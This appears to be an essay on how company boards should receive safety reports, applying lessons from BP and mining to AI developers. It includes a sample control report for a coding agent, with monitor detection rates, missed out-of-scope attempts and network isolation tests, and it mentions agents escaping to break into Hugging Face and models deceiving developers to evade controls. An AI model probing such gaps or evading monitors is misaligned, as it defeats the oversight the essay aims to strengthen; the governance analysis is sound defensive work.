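More recent figures from mining support the panel's point. The injury rate reported by ICMM's members fell from 5.07 per million hours worked in 2012 to 2.21 in 2025, the lowest on record. But CIM Magazine reports that deaths have generally risen since 2021, and that ICMM found no consistent correlation between companies' injury rates and their death rates. Five of the 14 members with no deaths in 2025 had above-average injury rates.

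An AI company could repeat BP's mistake by treating routine performance figures as evidence that its safety controls work. Suppose the board learns that the company's coding agent broke 40% fewer programs this quarter and that complaints from programmers halved. Both results are welcome, but neither shows whether the agent can reach an outside system through the build service.

The Baker Panel wanted BP's board to monitor process safety itself. According to Chemical Processing's *Panel blasts BP's safety practices*, the panel recommended that the board hire an independent monitor to report to it every year for at least five years, and that the board report publicly on its progress. The Chemical Safety Board also asked BP to appoint a director with process safety expertise, which would help because a board that doesn't understand a hazard is unlikely to notice when a report omits it.

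### Hazards that disappear from the report

A board can also stop paying attention to a hazard when several years pass without an accident. Hopkins (2023), in *Mining industry fatality statistics*, describes this happening in the safety reports of the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM). In 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed in Brumadinho, Brazil, and killed 270 people. ICMM discussed the safety of such dams in its reports for 2019 and 2020, but not in those for 2021 and 2022, when it treated Brumadinho as an exception and found that deaths were falling. With the disaster included, deaths rose from 360 in the first five years of the data to 459 in the last five. Hopkins finds neither trend satisfactory, because whether deaths appear to rise or fall depends on a single event.

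He recommends discussing the hazard every year and reporting events that are common enough to show a trend, such as dam failures that killed nobody. At a single site, he would count failures of critical controls. The company can apply this by giving every severe event, even one that has never happened, a permanent place in the board's report.

The rules for which incidents to count matter too. In 2015 another Brazilian dam failed and killed 19 people, but ICMM's figures omitted them because the firm that ran the dam was not a member, even though one of the firm's two owners was. AI developers also have to decide whether to count incidents in systems that other organizations run. Some of Anthropic's intrusions in 2026 came from test environments that a partner ran, so a report that covered only Anthropic's own computers would have missed them.

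### What goes wrong with control reports

Mining companies have used critical control management for over ten years. Wilkinson's *Preventing unwanted events critical controls* (2024) draws on a survey of ten mines and quarries in Queensland, Australia, and on work in several other countries. Wilkinson, who helped develop the original guidance, found both good practice and room for significant improvement, and recommends ways to get a clear picture of controls without too much paperwork. Deakin's *Critical Control Management, Our journey so far and the road ahead* compares the programmes of six ICMM members and proposes making critical controls part of how companies measure safety performance.

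The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) says that many organisations still treat critical controls as a compliance exercise, with long checklists and reporting systems that front-line workers don't recognise. This is the firm's impression of an industry to which it sells advice, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

Checking that a control is in place is a poor substitute for checking that it works. ICMM assessed 26 fatal incidents from 2025 and judged that the main failure was poor execution of a control in 19, poor design in five, and an absent or unidentified control in two, according to CIM Magazine. Before up to 24 of these incidents, a manager might have truthfully reported that the company had a control for the hazard. An earlier review of mining deaths also found that controls were typically ineffective rather than missing, according to the engineering magazine Create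 Digital.

Wolters Kluwer (2022) recommends that verification combine several kinds of evidence, from watching the work to reviewing the systems behind it. Someone verifying the monitor could read a sample of its verdicts as well as the daily record showing that it was connected.

Injuries can also draw attention away from catastrophic hazards. Noetic's *Process Safety Management* (2022), a paper for Queensland's mine safety regulator, observes that injuries are often more visible in reports because they happen more often. This is true even in companies with established ways of reporting on catastrophic risks. Noetic also found little guidance on these hazards for senior leaders in mining. East Coast Coal's working group worried that it would overstep by telling the board what to read, until the chief operating officer explained that neither the board nor the leadership team knew what they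 needed.

ICMM warns that if a control is always green, the reporting may be defective or the owner may need more training. Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose each of five controls has a 10% chance of falling below its standard in any quarter, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 ratings in a year are green is

0.9^20 ≈ 12%

If a company reports every control as green for a year, either its controls are unusually good or it rates them too generously. The board can find out which by asking someone independent to repeat a few of the checks behind those ratings.

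### A one-page report for the coding agent

Suppose the company has used the same agent for six months and its board is about to receive the second quarterly report, which could read as follows.

**Coding agent: state of controls, months four to six**

| Control | Standard | Latest result | Size and age of the evidence | Overdue checks | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Lets out fewer than 1 in 100 connections to unapproved addresses | Let out 1 | 473 tests, 20 days old | Review of the approved list, 35 days late | Head of networks |
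| Monitor, listed kinds | Catches at least 99% | Caught all | 299 tests, 75 days old, on the previous version | Retest after the supplier's update 67 days ago | Head of security |
| Monitor, unfamiliar kinds | Catches at least 80% | Caught 14 (70%) | 20 tests, 75 days old, on the previous version | The same retest | Head of security |
| Checkpoints | Block every request that matches no task | Blocked all, but 20 of 50 sampled tasks allowed "all systems" | 300 tests, 12 days old | None | Head of infrastructure |
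| Stop and revocation | Agent halted within 5 minutes, keys cancelled within 10 | Met in 2 drills; at night, the halt took 14 minutes | 3 drills, the last 40 days ago | None | Head of operations |
| Backups | Full recovery within 8 hours | Recovered in 6 hours | 1 trial, 200 days old | Trial recovery, 20 days late | Database manager |

**What we do not know**

- This quarter, 18 of the 600 out-of-scope attempts we recognised were of kinds we had never seen. We estimate a 3% chance that the next attempt will be of a new kind.
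- If the monitor is as good as in its last tests, it misses nearly four attempts a month. You set a limit of two successful ones. Other controls may stop some of the four, but we have not tested them together with the monitor.
- We have no estimate for attempts that we cannot recognise.
- We are relying on judgement when we say that the updated monitor is as good as the old one, and that we have found every system that needs a checkpoint. We were recently wrong about the second: the server from which customers download our software has no checkpoint and no owner.

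**Decision requested**

We recommend restricting the agent to test servers until we have retested the monitor, corrected the task scopes and protected the download server. We expect this to take three weeks, during which programmers will do the agent's other work by hand. If you prefer to keep the agent in full use, we ask you to record that you accept the present risk.

The 3% comes from the Good-Turing estimate. The log of 1,200 attempts since the agent's installation contains 36 kinds that occurred exactly once, and 36 / 1,200 is 3%. The figure of nearly four missed attempts assumes, as before, that the monitor misses 1% of listed kinds and 30% of new ones. With about six new ones among 200 attempts a month, it misses

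0.01 × 194 + 0.3 × 6 ≈ 3.7

The report gives the number of tests because a percentage alone can mislead. A monitor that catches 14 of 20 unfamiliar kinds could have a true detection rate from about 46% to 88%, so it might meet its standard of 80% or fall far short. A director who saw only "70%" would think the shortfall was certain. Three drills are too few to show how often the night shift is slow, but one slow night is a good reason to run more.

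Requesting a decision requires the directors to choose between the restriction and the risk, and lets anyone check later what they chose and what they knew. Without that request, a board can easily discuss a worrying report, thank its author and move on.

### The same facts as traffic lights

The company could have sent its board this version.

| Control | Rating | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Green | Within standard |
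| Monitor | Green | Caught 299 of 299 test actions |
| Checkpoints | Green | Blocked all test requests |
| Stop and revocation | Amber | One of three drills was slow |
| Backups | Green | Recovery within target |
| Overall | Green | Repeat the night drill |

All the comments are true. The overall rating is an average of the control ratings, which ICMM allows, but ICMM's other option, taking the lowest, would have made it amber. A board that read this table would probably spend its time on the night drill and leave the agent in full use. It wouldn't learn that the company had replaced the monitor after testing it, or that the monitor had done badly on unfamiliar kinds. The download server isn't in the table because it has no control to rate.

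Traffic-light ratings are still useful, because the directors of a large company might be responsible for overseeing the risk of fifty severe events and couldn't read a page on each every quarter. Wolters Kluwer suggests a dashboard that covers the events, controls, checks, owners and required actions at every site. Colours can then show directors which pages to read first.

The company could make its colours more informative with three changes. It could use the lowest rating instead of the average. It could add grey for a control whose evidence is out of date or comes from an earlier version, which would turn the monitor grey. It could also add a row for failures that nobody has listed. The board will soon ignore a row that is always red, so this one needs a measurable limit. It could be red whenever the expected number of missed attempts, including those of new kinds, exceeds the board's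 limit of two. The row would be red this quarter, but a better monitor could turn it green. Even then, it would cover only the attempts that the company can recognise.

### What AI developers report, and to whom

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues base the roles in their frontier AI framework on those used in banks and other industries. Each risk has an owner who manages it. A committee of managers makes the main decisions, and a risk officer advises and challenges them. Internal auditors, independent of those managers, check whether the process works, and a board committee oversees the whole arrangement. This division is useful because the board hears about a model's risks from more than just the people who want to release it.

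The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, defines similar roles for oversight, ownership, support and assurance. Signatories also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model the code covers. They must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to meet both this code and California's law on frontier AI. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees the risks for EU purposes. OpenAI presents important changes to the framework to that board and to the safety committee of its foundation's board, but the framework sets no schedule for telling either board whether individual safeguards meet their standards.

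OpenAI commits not to deploy a model if the risks that remain after safeguards exceed an acceptable level. When it accepts the risks, it records why, including foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. This record is similar to the company's list of claims that rest on judgement, and a later reader can use it to check whether the reasons still hold.

For models under the EU rules, OpenAI will update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think its case for accepting the risks has been seriously undermined. For its most capable models, it will also consider an update every six months, but may skip it if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed or if a more capable model is due within a month. Under the first exception, OpenAI could miss a safeguard that has slowly weakened while the model stayed the same. The second saves work on a model that is about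 to be replaced, but customers may keep using that model.

Anthropic's policy of February 2026 separates reports on current safeguards from plans for future ones. In its Risk Reports, the company explains what its models can do, how they might cause harm and which safeguards are in place. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it sets public goals for better safeguards. This separation prevents readers from mistaking a planned safeguard for a working one. But the goals are not binding commitments, so readers need to check the next Risk Report to see whether Anthropic has met them.

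California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm, so developers don't have to report many precursors to harm. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

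The law also requires large developers to let employees report serious dangers anonymously, and to share these reports with the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter. This could be the most useful provision for finding unlisted failures, since an employee can report something strange that fits none of the categories in the official reports.

| Practice | Does it reach somebody who can stop work? | What does it provide for unlisted failures? |
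|---|---|---|
| Campos and colleagues' framework | Yes, if the company gives the managers' or the board's committee that power | Testing without a fixed list of risks, and revision of the risk model |
| EU code of practice | Yes: the developer's leaders, and the European Commission, which can have a model withdrawn from the EU market | Developers must consider risks beyond four named ones, and include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour |
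| OpenAI's framework | Partly: the foundation's safety committee can halt a release, but has no scheduled report on each safeguard | It covers "foreseeable and material" risks in four categories, with no separate search for others |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Yes: its chief executive has already delayed a model's training | They follow the ways of causing harm that Anthropic has identified |
| SB 53 | Partly: directors see employees' concerns, but the Office of Emergency Services can't halt a model | It covers "foreseeable and material" risks, though employees may notice others |

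The EU code goes furthest on both questions, but the Commission can withdraw only models that are on the market, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing.

When a report arrives may matter as much as who receives it. The team at OpenAI that saw an agent reach the internet in late May had about six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. A quarterly report to directors could easily have arrived too late, and incident-reporting deadlines generally start only after something serious enough to report has happened. The company should therefore let any employee send an odd observation straight to the owner of the event, who must reply within a day and can halt the agent while somebody investigates.
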